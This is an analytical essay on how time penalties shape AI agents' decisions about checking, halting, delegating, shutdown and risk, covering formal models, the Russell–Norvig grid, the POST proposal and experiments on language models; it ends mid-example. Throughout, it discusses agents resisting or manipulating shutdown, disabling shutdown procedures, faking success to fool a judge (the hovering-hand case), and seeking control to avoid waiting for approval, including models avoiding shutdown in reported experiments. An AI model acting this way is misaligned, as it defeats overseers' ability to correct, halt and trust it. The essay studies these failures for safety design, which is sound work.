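In the yes/no question, the same discount made the agent stop, because it collected its prize only when it answered and each check delayed that. The paperclip agent has very probably collected its prize already. The discount gives it a reason to finish quickly and then check quickly, because an early correction is worth more than a late one. A step cost that runs until the agent achieves its goal makes checking slightly more attractive, because if the agent has not really succeeded, the cost is still adding up and a correction would stop it.

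Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow argues that it would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop new technology, since that would only delay the milk. This is plausible until the milk is delivered. Afterwards, the agent may still slightly doubt that it delivered the right carton, and gathering resources to investigate would no longer delay the delivery.

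The agent may put off checking while other tasks offer larger gains. Once it has finished them all, it has a reason to go back and check each one.

### Timing the agent's operation

Now suppose that the paperclips are worth 1 whenever the agent makes them, but that it loses c for every step it operates. Another check is then worthwhile only if its expected gain exceeds the penalty for the time it takes. With ε = 0.000001 and c = 0.0001, even a check that was certain to find and correct any fault would gain at most 0.000001, a hundredth of the penalty for a single step, so the agent does better to halt.

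The agent should have halted earlier. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to a fault when it finishes the batch. Each check takes one step, finds an existing fault with probability 0.9 and never raises a false alarm, and the agent can correct any fault immediately.

| Clean checks so far | Chance of a fault | Gain from the next check | Better choice at c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.009 | Check |
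| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Check |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | Halt |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | Halt |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | Halt |

The agent makes two checks and halts with a doubt of about one in ten thousand. Looking one step ahead is enough here, unlike in the yes/no question, because each clean check reduces the benefit of the next one. The number of checks depends on the stakes as well as on c. If the paperclips were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the agent would make five checks.

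A discount factor also works if it runs until the agent halts. With γ = 0.9999, each extra step removes about 0.0001 of the prize, so the agent again stops after two clean checks. Which event the penalty times therefore matters more here than whether the penalty is a discount or a step cost.

A commenter in *A Little Puzzle about Termination* proposes such a goal, which is to make 32 paperclips and halt as quickly as possible. The discussion also considers a rule that stops the agent once it is sufficiently confident. Other commenters object that an agent able to rewrite itself would have a reason to delete this rule, because continuing would raise its expected utility. If the designer instead puts the confidence threshold in the utility function, the agent has a reason to raise its confidence by any means, including self-deception. A penalty for operating avoids both problems, because it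 is part of what the agent maximises and the reward still depends on real paperclips.

### Timing the declaration

Designers often cannot observe whether an agent has achieved its goal, but they can easily record when it declares success. If every declaration were worth 1, the agent in the ten-step job would declare success immediately and never do the job. The value of a declaration must therefore depend on whether it is true.

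It also matters when the designer judges whether a declaration is true. If a declaration counts as true whenever the goal is eventually achieved, the agent can end the penalty by declaring at once and do the work later. If the designer judges it by the state of the world at the moment of the declaration, declaring at once is worth 0 and declaring at step 10, when the goal has been achieved, is worth 0.9. The difference in value between a true and a false declaration must also be larger than the time penalty for doing the work. If a false declaration were worth 0.95, the agent would make one immediately.

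The yes/no question uses this kind of clock, and the answer is scored for accuracy when the agent gives it. Nothing the agent does afterwards can change its score, so it has no reason to keep checking, but it also has no reason to halt. A designer who wants it to halt should make the run end when the agent answers.

The remaining weakness is that the judge can be fooled. Goldstein and Robinson describe how programmers tried to train an AI to pick up a simulated ball, but the AI learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that observers thought it had grasped it. A time penalty can make such a trick more attractive. If picking up the ball takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a penalty of 0.01 per step makes the fake worth 0.97 and the real grasp worth 0.90. Without the penalty, both would be worth 1.

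### Work left to other machines

An agent penalised only for its own operating time can increase its utility by delegating. In the table of plans, it takes two steps to start a second machine and then halts, which gives a value of 0.98 instead of 0.90. If the second machine isn't penalised for operating time, it may keep checking forever. The first agent would have no reason to prevent this, because the extra checks make success slightly more likely.

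The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for the operation of every machine it starts, as a commenter suggests in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of the shutdown problem, similarly defines shutdown to cover the AI system and any subagents.

The difficulty is deciding which machines to include. If the penalty covers only programs the agent writes itself, the agent can avoid it by persuading a person to write one. If it covers everything the agent has influenced, the agent has a reason to stop people from working too. Similarly, Goldstein and Robinson mention that an agent that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy has shut down.

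They are less worried about subagents in general. They argue that an AI building another AI faces the same risks as a human designer, and so has a reason to build a safe one. But a subagent that misbehaves after its maker has shut down cannot affect the maker's shutdown, so the maker would need some other reason to care. An agent with a paperclip goal may even want a helper that never stops checking.

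### Hard cut-offs

A designer could instead make the agent indifferent to anything that happens after a deadline. If the goal is that a million paperclips exist at noon, checking after noon can't make success more likely. Similarly, an agent asked for milk within the next ten minutes has no reason to investigate the carton an hour later. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that agents with such goals may be particularly unlikely to keep checking endlessly.

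Before noon, however, checking still carries no penalty. An agent that finishes at eleven will spend the remaining hour checking, using any resources it can gather. *Superintelligence 12* notes that a short time horizon makes long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. This offers less protection against an agent that can do a great deal in an hour.

The cut-off also depends on the agent's measure of time. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent unsure of the time may go on checking. Suppose its clock reads one minute past noon, but it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the clock is fast and it is not yet noon. If the clock is right, nothing the agent does matters, so its choice depends entirely on the case in which the clock is wrong and another check could still help. If its doubt about the paperclips is also one in a million, the check gains at most 0.000000000001,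 which is still better than nothing. A penalty of 0.0001 for operating would outweigh this gain by a factor of a hundred million.

The designer could remove the doubt by defining noon as the moment when the agent's own clock reads 12:00. But then an agent running late can gain time by stopping the clock. An agent whose goal refers to real noon has no reason to do this, since changing the clock would not change the time. A clock that the agent can read but not alter would reduce both problems.

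Another proposal is to have the agent make as many paperclips as it can until noon and then run a shutdown procedure. If paperclips made after noon still count, the agent has a reason to disable the procedure or leave a second machine running. If they don't count, it has no such reason, but it is also indifferent to any harm its work causes after noon.

If the deadline repeats, as with a yearly quota of paperclips, checking the last quota takes resources away from meeting the next one. But the agent then always has unfinished work, and so always has a reason to stay in operation.

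### Seeking and resisting shutdown

A penalty for each step the agent operates gives it a preference about shutdown that reverses when it finishes its task. Four steps into the ten-step job, an agent that loses 0.01 per step expects to gain 0.94 by continuing, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Once it has finished, each further step only loses it utility, so it will halt itself if it can. If only people can switch it off and it expects them to take 50 steps, it could gain up to 0.5 by getting them to do it immediately. A designer can remove most of the incentive to influence people in this way by giving the agent an action that halts it.

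*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses the extreme case for a version of AIXI that knows how its environment works. It defines death as the end of all observations and actions, and proves that for this agent death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

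Subtracting the same amount from every reward can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, because a dead agent escapes the subtraction. An operating cost can have the same effect once there is no prize left to win, because every remaining reward is negative. Martin and colleagues caution that no computer could run the agents they study, and that practical systems may behave differently.

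Goldstein and Robinson propose using this behaviour. Their AI has shutdown as its only final goal, but its designers put obstacles in the way and remove them when it completes tasks. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open only by doing its work or by cracking a cryptographic code. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using its new ability against people.

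A running agent can also be certain that it has not yet shut down, and once it has, it can no longer check, so any excessive caution has to come before shutdown. For instance, an agent might fear that a failed attempt to shut down would prevent it from ever trying again, and so try to disempower people first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be riskier than a straightforward attempt, because people might block it.

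Training could also instil a slightly different goal from the one intended. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing the button, and disconnect it so that it can keep pressing. One that seeks only temporary shutdown may set up defences for the time it is off.

In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, Nate Soares and colleagues make the best-known objection, arguing that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might, for example, produce disturbing images until someone turned it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the AI is at least off afterwards, so its designers can correct the environment and try again. Their answer assumes that the AI does no serious damage before it is shut down.

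They also suggest a slow shutdown as a deterrent, in which the designers would reduce a misbehaving AI's computing power until it was almost off and could no longer manipulate anyone. But if the AI values shutdown equally whenever it comes, and still expects to shut down in the end, a slow shutdown is no worse for it than a fast one. The deterrent depends on a time penalty that makes earlier shutdown better.

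### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, cites two theorems, one of them his own, showing that under apparently mild conditions agents are rarely indifferent about when they shut down. If an agent considers a short life and a long life equally good, any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. An agent with an operating cost is indifferent only when the expected gain from continuing exactly equals the cost.

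*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Thornley's theorem about an agent that can make someone more or less likely to press a shutdown button. According to the theorem, the agent prevents the press if it prefers the outcome without one, and causes the press if it prefers the outcome with one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the shutdown problem reject this assumption.

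Thorstad also questions how much experiments have shown. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to comply reduced the rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. In a follow-up with three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had been told to complete a task. The experiment does not show that they valued continued operation for its own sake.

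Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step life and any twenty-step life, even if one of them is made much better. This means it chooses between them at random. No utility function can represent such preferences, because they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that any two options be comparable.

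In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or pay one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

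An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the POST agent allows it.

This step requires that the agent will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Thornley compares the agent to a customer at an ice cream shop that picks flavours by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The argument also requires that resisting leaves the agent worse off for at least one length and better off for none. If resisting never left the agent worse off, the argument would not rule it out.

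Thornley and colleagues trained simple reinforcement learning agents by giving them less reward when they repeatedly chose trajectories of the same length, and Thornley reports that the method worked well. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the evidence of danger may not justify that loss.

POST also changes which time penalties have any effect. A penalty on running time subtracts the same amount from every trajectory of a given length, so it cannot change a POST agent's preferences. Such an agent would use any remaining time for further checks, as it would without the penalty.

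The designer can instead penalise each check and apply no penalty while the agent is idle. Suppose the agent has finished its paperclips and two clean checks by step 12 of a 20-step trajectory. It can then stay idle or make eight more checks. With a penalty of 0.0001 per check, the extra checks reduce its utility by 0.0008 and add at most about 0.0001, so the agent prefers to stay idle.

The same penalty can help with an ordinary agent that maximises expected utility. Without it, waiting doesn't lower the agent's utility, so the agent has no reason to seek shutdown when it has finished its work. The penalty would still leave it with a reason to resist shutdown before then, and to pass its checks to another machine unless the penalty also covers that machine's work.

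## What a strong time penalty makes an agent risk or neglect

A time penalty gives an agent a reason to take a faster route even when that route is more dangerous. If the penalty is strong enough, the agent can get more utility from failing immediately than from succeeding later.

### A grid with two exits

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a small grid to show this in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows:

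| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | Exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | Wall | | Exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | Start | | | |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the task ends when it enters an exit. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every move reduces the agent's utility by c, which is 0.04 in the main example, so an agent that reaches the +1 exit in ten moves ends with a utility of 0.6.

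The choice is clearest at column 3, row 1, which the textbook writes as (3,1). If it never slips, the agent can reach the +1 exit from there in three moves by going up past the −1 exit, or in seven by going left around the wall. The penalty ranges in the table below come from the third edition of the textbook, and the table's last two columns come from solving the equations for each policy.

| Cost per move | Best policy from (3,1) | Average moves | Chance of the −1 exit |
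|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0221 | Long way round, with no risk at all | 10.3 | 0 |
| 0.04 | Long way round, with a small risk after a slip | 8.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Shortcut past the −1 exit | 3.8 | 13.5% |
| Above 1.6284 | Straight to the −1 exit | 2.5 | 98.9% |

Russell and Norvig count six more policies that are best in the gaps between these ranges. Solving the equations by hand confirms the thresholds of 0.0221 and 0.0850 but gives about 0.453 and 1.650 for the other two thresholds.

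The changes are abrupt because the value of any fixed policy is linear in c (see the hint in AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7*). That value is the chance of reaching the +1 exit minus the chance of reaching the −1 exit, minus c times the average number of moves. From (3,1), the policy in the second row is worth 0.948 − 8.4c and the one in the third row is worth 0.729 − 3.8c, so the riskier policy is better once c exceeds about 0.048. An intermediate policy makes the shortcut worthwhile at a slightly lower c, about 0.045, so the choice at 0.04 is close. At 0.04, Hahsler's *MDP* gets 0.651 for the detour and 0.633 for the shortcut in a version where the final move into an exit is free.

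Avoiding all risk takes time. At (3,2), beside the −1 exit, the most cautious agent keeps pushing left against the wall until it slips up or down. In the corner at (4,1), below the −1 exit, it pushes down against the edge until it slips left. It needs about 20 moves on average to reach the +1 exit from that corner.

At the other extreme, the penalty for each move is so large that the agent should end the task as soon as possible. From (3,2), the −1 exit is one move away and the +1 exit is two. If the agent never slipped, it should choose the −1 exit when c exceeded 2, the difference between the two rewards. Slips lower this threshold to 1.65, because an agent that aims for the +1 exit may take extra moves or end up in the −1 exit anyway.

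Two sets of university lecture notes give different moves for this square when the time penalty is above 1.6284. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, has the agent aim for the +1 exit, while *Markov Decision Process* has it walk into the −1 exit. Gao's version is right only up to a penalty of 1.65. At a penalty of 2, for example, walking into the −1 exit is worth −3.57 and aiming for the +1 exit is worth −3.90.

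If each move earns a reward instead of incurring a penalty, the agent avoids both exits and never finishes. As the penalty per move, c, rises from slightly below zero to well above it, the agent goes from delaying forever to deliberately failing.

Other time penalties also change the choice at (3,1). Russell and Norvig note that an agent with only three steps left has to go up to have any chance of reaching the +1 exit, while one with 100 steps left has time to go left. The agent with three steps left succeeds with probability 0.8³, or 51%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no step cost, the shortcut is also worth more than going left, 0.475 against 0.404. But a discount factor alone never makes the agent head for the −1 exit, because it can always stay away from both exits, which is worth 0.

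### How much success an agent gives up for speed

Suppose a slow plan succeeds with probability p at step T, and a fast one succeeds with probability q at step T − n. Failure is worth 0. With a discount factor γ, the agent prefers the fast plan if q · γ^(T−n) is larger than p · γ^T, which simplifies to

q > p · γ^n

To finish n steps sooner, the agent will accept any proportional drop in its chance of success smaller than 1 − γ^n, however long the task takes overall.

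| Discount factor | To save 1 step | To save 10 steps | To save 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| γ = 0.9 | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step has a plan that includes a ten-step safety test and is 98% likely to succeed. Since 0.95^10 is about 0.599, the agent will skip the test if its chance of success without it is above 0.98 × 0.599, or 58.7%. Exponential decay also makes the agent prefer to gamble on the finishing date, but that is a separate effect. A language model trained under a length penalty can make a similar trade by answering sooner and less accurately.

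With a step cost of c, and success worth 1 more than failure, the agent will accept a drop of at most cn in its chance of success to save n steps. At c = 0.01, it would skip the ten-step test if its chance of success without the test stayed above 88%. As in the yes/no question, higher stakes make this agent more careful. If success were worth 10 more than failure, it would accept a drop of at most one percentage point to skip the test.

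These calculations assume that failure does no damage. If a failed attempt does damage worth −10, the agent with γ = 0.95 will skip the test only if its chance of success without it stays above 95.2%, rather than 58.7%. That is much better, but the agent may still more than double its chance of failing, from 2% to as much as 4.8%.

### Harms left out of the utility function

An agent has no reason to avoid damage that its utility function leaves out. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives the standard illustration. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, which changes the probabilities of future events to bring about whatever outcome you specify. You ask for her to be far from the centre of the building. The building explodes and throws her body clear.

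The essay is about how hard it is to state a wish completely, and its argument does not depend on a time penalty. But a demand for speed makes the bad outcome more likely. Firefighters could carry her 100 metres away within twenty minutes, and such rescues are much more common than explosions that throw someone clear. No ordinary rescue could move her that far within five seconds.

A time penalty can also make an agent prefer a harmful plan to a harmless one that it would otherwise value equally. Suppose the mail robot can go round a laboratory, or save two steps by driving through it and ruining an experiment. If its utility function depends only on the mail and has no time penalty, the robot values both routes equally. With any discount factor below 1, even 0.999999, it strictly prefers the route that ruins the experiment.

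If the utility function leaves out the experiment, reducing the time penalty does not stop the robot from ruining it, because even a small penalty favours the shorter route through the laboratory. If the function includes the experiment, the size of the penalty matters. Saving two steps gains about 2% of the prize at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and 0.2% at γ = 0.999. If ruining the experiment lowers utility by 1% of the prize, the robot goes through the laboratory at γ = 0.99 and round it at γ = 0.999.

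### Harms that come late

A discount factor shrinks late harms as well as late prizes, which is why the agent facing an unrewarded repair did best to put it off forever. With γ = 0.99, an event 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.0066. An agent would therefore take a prize now even if it caused a harm 100 times as large 500 steps later, because that harm would count for only 0.66 of the prize.

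A step cost does not reduce the weight of late harms, but a deadline utility gives no weight to harm that comes after the deadline unless the designer adds a separate term for it.

The designer could discount the prize and leave the harm at full weight, but this can make the agent inconsistent. Suppose the agent will be offered a prize of 1 that comes with a harm of 0.5, both ten steps after the start, and γ = 0.9. At the start, the prize is worth 0.349, less than the harm, so the agent plans to refuse. If it measures delay from the present, the prize is worth 1 at step ten, and it accepts. Measuring delay from a fixed date prevents this reversal, as it does under hyperbolic decay.

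### Whether impatience reduces power-seeking

Resources, influence and continued operation are useful for many goals, so an agent may seek them whatever its goal is. A time penalty might weaken this motive, since gathering resources takes time and the benefits come later.

Turner and colleagues analyse the motive mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), asking what the best policy does for most possible reward functions. Some of their results hold for every discount factor from 0 to 1, but only in environments that meet symmetry conditions they describe as hard to satisfy. Roughly, the options available after one action must include a matching copy of those available after another.

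The broader results assume that γ = 1 and that policies are ranked by long-run average reward, which temporary losses do not affect. Under most reward functions, the best policy then leads to parts of the environment where the agent has more long-run options. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so the best policy usually avoids it.

A small example shows what impatience changes. Suppose an agent can shut down immediately, or pass through d intermediate states and then choose one of three final states to stay in forever. The reward for each state, including shutdown, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all these numbers. The intermediate states give 1/2 on average, while the best of the three final states gives 3/4. The probability that avoiding shutdown is best works out as

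1/2 + γ^d / 4

At γ = 1, this is 75% at any distance. With γ = 0.9, it is 72.5% when the choice is one step away and 53% when it is 20 steps away. With γ = 0.99, it is still 70% at 20 steps. So an impatient agent has less reason to avoid shutdown for the sake of distant options, but nearby options still matter to it.

Impatience may also change the kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures power by how well an agent could pursue a range of goals from its current position. This measure depends on the discount factor, γ. The work suggests that agents with γ near 0 might accumulate short-term power, and agents with γ near 1 long-term power. It also proves that at γ = 1, staying put is at least as power-seeking as any other action, because the agent keeps all its options and loses nothing by waiting.

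These results are based on counting reward functions, so we can't use them to predict what an agent with a particular goal will do. If the goal includes a time penalty, resources have a further use because they can help the agent finish faster.

Suppose a job requires W units of work, and the agent initially does one unit per step. Each step it spends gathering resources raises its speed by 0.1. If it gathers for s steps and then works, it finishes at step

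s + W / (1 + 0.1s)

For a job of 10 units, the agent should start work immediately. For a job of 1,000 units, it should first spend 90 steps gathering resources, which makes it ten times as fast, and then finish the job in another 100, for a total of 190 steps instead of 1,000. If the goal were only to "reach X", the agent would be indifferent between starting immediately and gathering resources first.

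The best amount of gathering does not depend on how strong the penalty is, because finishing at step 190 is better than finishing at step 1,000 for every discount factor below 1 and every positive step cost. Gallow's milk-delivering agent has no reason to develop new technology because its errand is short, but a larger job can justify a lot of preparation, however impatient the agent is.

The result is different for an agent that earns rewards as it goes. Suppose it earns 1 per step, and can spend 20 steps earning nothing to earn 5 per step forever afterwards. The investment is worthwhile only if 5γ^20 is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.923, so a strong enough discount removes the motive to invest.

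A time penalty is a weak safeguard against power-seeking. It discourages investments that pay off beyond the agent's effective horizon, but encourages any that help the agent finish sooner. People can also delay an agent, for example by making it wait for approval, so the penalty gives it a reason to avoid requesting approval or to gain enough control that it does not need it.

### Smaller penalties, constraints and giving up

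The simplest remedy is a smaller penalty. In the grid, when the penalty per move falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the agent no longer takes the shortcut and avoids all risk. More generally, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the share of its chance of success that an agent will give up to save ten steps from 9.6% to 1%. But an agent with a smaller penalty may wait much longer before it acts, and it still prefers a faster plan if the utility function omits that plan's harms. A smaller penalty also doesn't change the best amount of resource-gathering in the 1,000-unit job.

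The designer could instead impose a constraint, so that the agent chooses the fastest policy among those whose chance of harm is below some limit. Increasing the time penalty would then never push the risk above that limit. For example, the designer could require the agent at (3,1) to keep its chance of reaching the −1 exit to at most 5%. The agent could no longer take the shortcut every time, even with a penalty of 0.1 per move.

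The agent still has a reason to take as much risk as the limit allows. If it can choose at random between the long way round, with a 2.6% risk of harm, and the shortcut, with a 13.5% risk, it can take the shortcut 22% of the time and stay within the limit. A limit of zero would prevent this, but outside a simple grid almost every action has some chance of causing harm, so the agent might have no permitted plan. The designer also has to list the harms, which brings back the problem of omissions, and the agent has to estimate their probabilities correctly. An error that makes a fast plan look safe is particularly damaging, because the time penalty leads the agent to choose that plan.

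Another remedy is to let the agent give up at any time for a stated value. In the grid, the agent walks into the −1 exit only because it has no better way to stop the penalty for each move. If it could stop anywhere for a value of 0, it would never choose that exit deliberately. With a penalty above about 0.15 per move, it would give up at the start.

The value of giving up has to suit the task. With a penalty of 0.04 per move, the start of the grid is worth 0.705, so an agent that could give up for 0.8 would do so immediately. If giving up were worth −5, the agent would still prefer the −1 exit when the penalty per move was large.

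Giving up can also do harm. A robot that stops halfway through a repair may leave a machine more dangerous than before, so the value of giving up should depend on what the agent leaves behind. An agent that can give up will also still take a shortcut if the shortcut is worth more. With a penalty of 0.1 per move, the shortcut from (3,1) is worth about 0.35, so an agent that could stop and receive 0 would still take it and accept a chance of more than one in ten of ending at the −1 exit.

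## Language models trained or prompted with a charge for steps and tokens

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Each token takes computing time, and when a model works as an agent, every search or test it runs also takes time and money. Researchers have tried to reduce this use by penalising models for tokens and steps, either by stating the penalty in the prompt or by including it in the training reward.

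### Training rewards and utility functions

The agents in earlier sections maximise a utility function by definition, but a training reward is less closely tied to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring stops when training ends. A model penalised for long answers may have learned to weigh the benefit of each further token against the penalty, or it may have learned only to write less. Either could do well on the training questions, but they would behave differently on a new question that warranted a long answer.

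A model may ignore a charge stated in its prompt or calculate badly with it. These experiments can therefore measure how close a model comes to the best policy for a given charge and whether it adapts when the charge changes, but they can't show that the model itself prefers earlier results.

### Paying for look-ups and tests

Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three problems, including the box problem that illustrated when to commit without checking. In each, a right answer is worth 1, multiplied by a discount for every look-up or test, and a wrong answer is worth 0. The prompt states the discounts, and their method, Calibrate-Then-Act, adds the probabilities that the model needs for the decision.

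| Method | Boxes: follows the best policy | Boxes: reward | Questions: reward | Files: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 | 0.244 | – |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 | 0.283 | 0.229 |
| Given probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 | – | – |
| Given probabilities, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 | 0.293 | 0.240 |
| Trained on the discounted reward | – | – | – | 0.259 |
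| Trained and given probabilities | – | – | – | 0.268 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 | – | – |

The box results come from 100 problems with three boxes each. To score well, the model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason in writing before acting. In one problem, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each check cut the prize to a fifth of its value. The best policy is to choose the second box without checking any, for an expected reward of 0.68. Without written reasoning, the model checked the first box, then the second, and then chose the third, a plan with an expected reward of about 0.05. The low scores of the models without probabilities are less informative, since those models could not know which box was most likely to hold the prize.

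In the question-answering task, the model answers 1,000 factual questions and may make one look-up before each answer. A look-up multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount that varies between 0.1 and 0.65. A model that always looked things up was right 57.8% of the time, and one that never did was right 22.6% of the time, but their average rewards after discounting were almost the same, 0.213 and 0.226. To do better, a model has to look up only what it probably doesn't know. At a discount of 0.65, a look-up is worthwhile if the model's chance of being right without it is below about 38%, and at 0.1 only if that chance is below about 6%.

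The average gap between Qwen3-8B's stated confidence and its accuracy was 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced this to 3 points by fitting a correction on separate questions, and gave the model the corrected confidence. It then made more look-ups when the charge for them was low and fewer when it was high. Without the corrected confidence, it adapted only weakly to the charge, and tended to answer whenever a plausible candidate came up in its reasoning. The correction raised the reward only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

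The third task is to answer a question about a data file whose format the model can't see. The model has to work out which character separates columns, which quotation mark is used, and whether to skip a header row. It can test any of these, or write code based on a guess and run it. File names give clues. For example, a name containing "tsv" suggests tabs. Running the code once reduces the reward by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as one test does, depending on the setting.

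The best order depends on how much each code run reduces the reward. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8, and the clues give a 30% chance of guessing the whole format. If each run multiplies the reward by 0.89, equivalent to half a test, running the code first and testing only after a failure has an expected reward of about 0.55, against 0.46 for making all three tests first. If each run multiplies it by 0.41, equivalent to four tests, testing first is better, at 0.21 against 0.18.

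Neither the prompted model nor the one trained on the discounted reward ever ran code before making a test, regardless of the penalty for running it. File names were linked to formats in the training data, but the trained model still settled on one fixed routine. Ding and colleagues then trained a tiny separate network to predict formats from file names. When the model was given this network's probabilities, it ran code first more often if the penalty for doing so was low.

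The benefit was modest here too. On 300 test files, the model trained with probabilities scored 0.022 higher than the one trained without them at the lowest penalty per run, and 0.012 higher at the next. The difference was not statistically significant at the two highest penalties. A fixed rule of running code first in the predicted format did about as well as the model trained with probabilities at the three lower penalties, and scored 0.029 lower at the highest. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having the prediction, and less from weighing it against the penalty.

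In Ding and colleagues' tests, the model earned 0.251 when given scrambled or uninformative probabilities, less than the 0.259 earned by the model trained without any. With confidently wrong probabilities, it earned 0.203. These results cast doubt on their claim that even noisy predictions help. Ding and colleagues note that their tasks are simpler than most real work, which offers more actions and takes longer.

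### Teaching a model when it knows enough

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) state an objective that discounts the final reward for each step the model takes, but their training method does not include a discount. They collect examples of good and bad moments to stop and train the model to imitate the right decision.

For medical diagnosis, they simulated doctor-patient conversations for 1,233 cases and measured after each exchange how often a separate model would make the right diagnosis. When an exchange raised this success rate by at least 50%, they labelled the moment after it "terminate". Then they replaced that exchange with a less useful one, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled the altered conversation "continue". The two versions differ only in the decisive information, so the model can't learn to decide from the conversation's length or tone. GPT-4o added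 a written explanation to each label.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way chose better moments to stop than a policy of always asking the same number of questions. The untrained model and one trained on ordinary examples did about as well as that policy on familiar kinds of case, and worse on dermatology cases. The untrained model rarely stopped, while the one trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. The altered pairs made the largest difference.

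The evidence that the written explanations help is weaker. The model classified 84.9% of the test conversations correctly without them and only 66.3% with them. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations improve the model's internal representations, because a simple classifier trained on those representations reached 77.4% with the explanations and 64.5% without them. But the classifier was tested on only about 30 conversations, and the error ranges overlap widely.

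The labels also don't depend on the penalty for asking a question. A designer who wanted a more hurried doctor would have to label the data again, whereas Ding and colleagues could change a number in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the conversations became longer. They rewarded the model for continuing until a correct diagnosis was at least 50% likely and for stopping once it was, again with no penalty for questions.

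They applied the same method to mathematics, labelling a point in the model's reasoning "terminate" if stopping there gave a higher chance of success than continuing. Without a time penalty, an ideal agent would never reach such a point, because extra information could not lower its expected utility. But a language model can drift from a correct solution or get stuck on something irrelevant, so more reasoning sometimes makes its answer worse. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, the trained model was more accurate than the original and used fewer tokens. A better stopping rule can therefore improve accuracy even without a time penalty.

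### How a length penalty works

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning short on 500 mathematics problems and made it answer immediately. With the first three-quarters of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved before. With half, it solved about three-quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Stopping early also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the later steps contribute little, but a quarter of the right answers is a lot to lose for halving the text. The complete reasoning averaged 2,391 tokens, so the last quarter uses about 600 tokens and adds at most 10 percentage points to the chance of a right answer. That is worthwhile only if the charge per token is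 below about 0.00017 of the prize.

A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers it as the output grows longer. With a charge of c per token and an answer of L tokens, there are two basic versions:

- Charging only right answers: 1 − cL if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong
- Charging every answer: 1 − cL if the answer is right, −cL if it is wrong

Suppose c is 1/6,144, so a 6,144-token answer loses the whole prize. The model can guess after 300 tokens with a 20% chance of being right, or reason for 3,000 tokens with a 60% chance.

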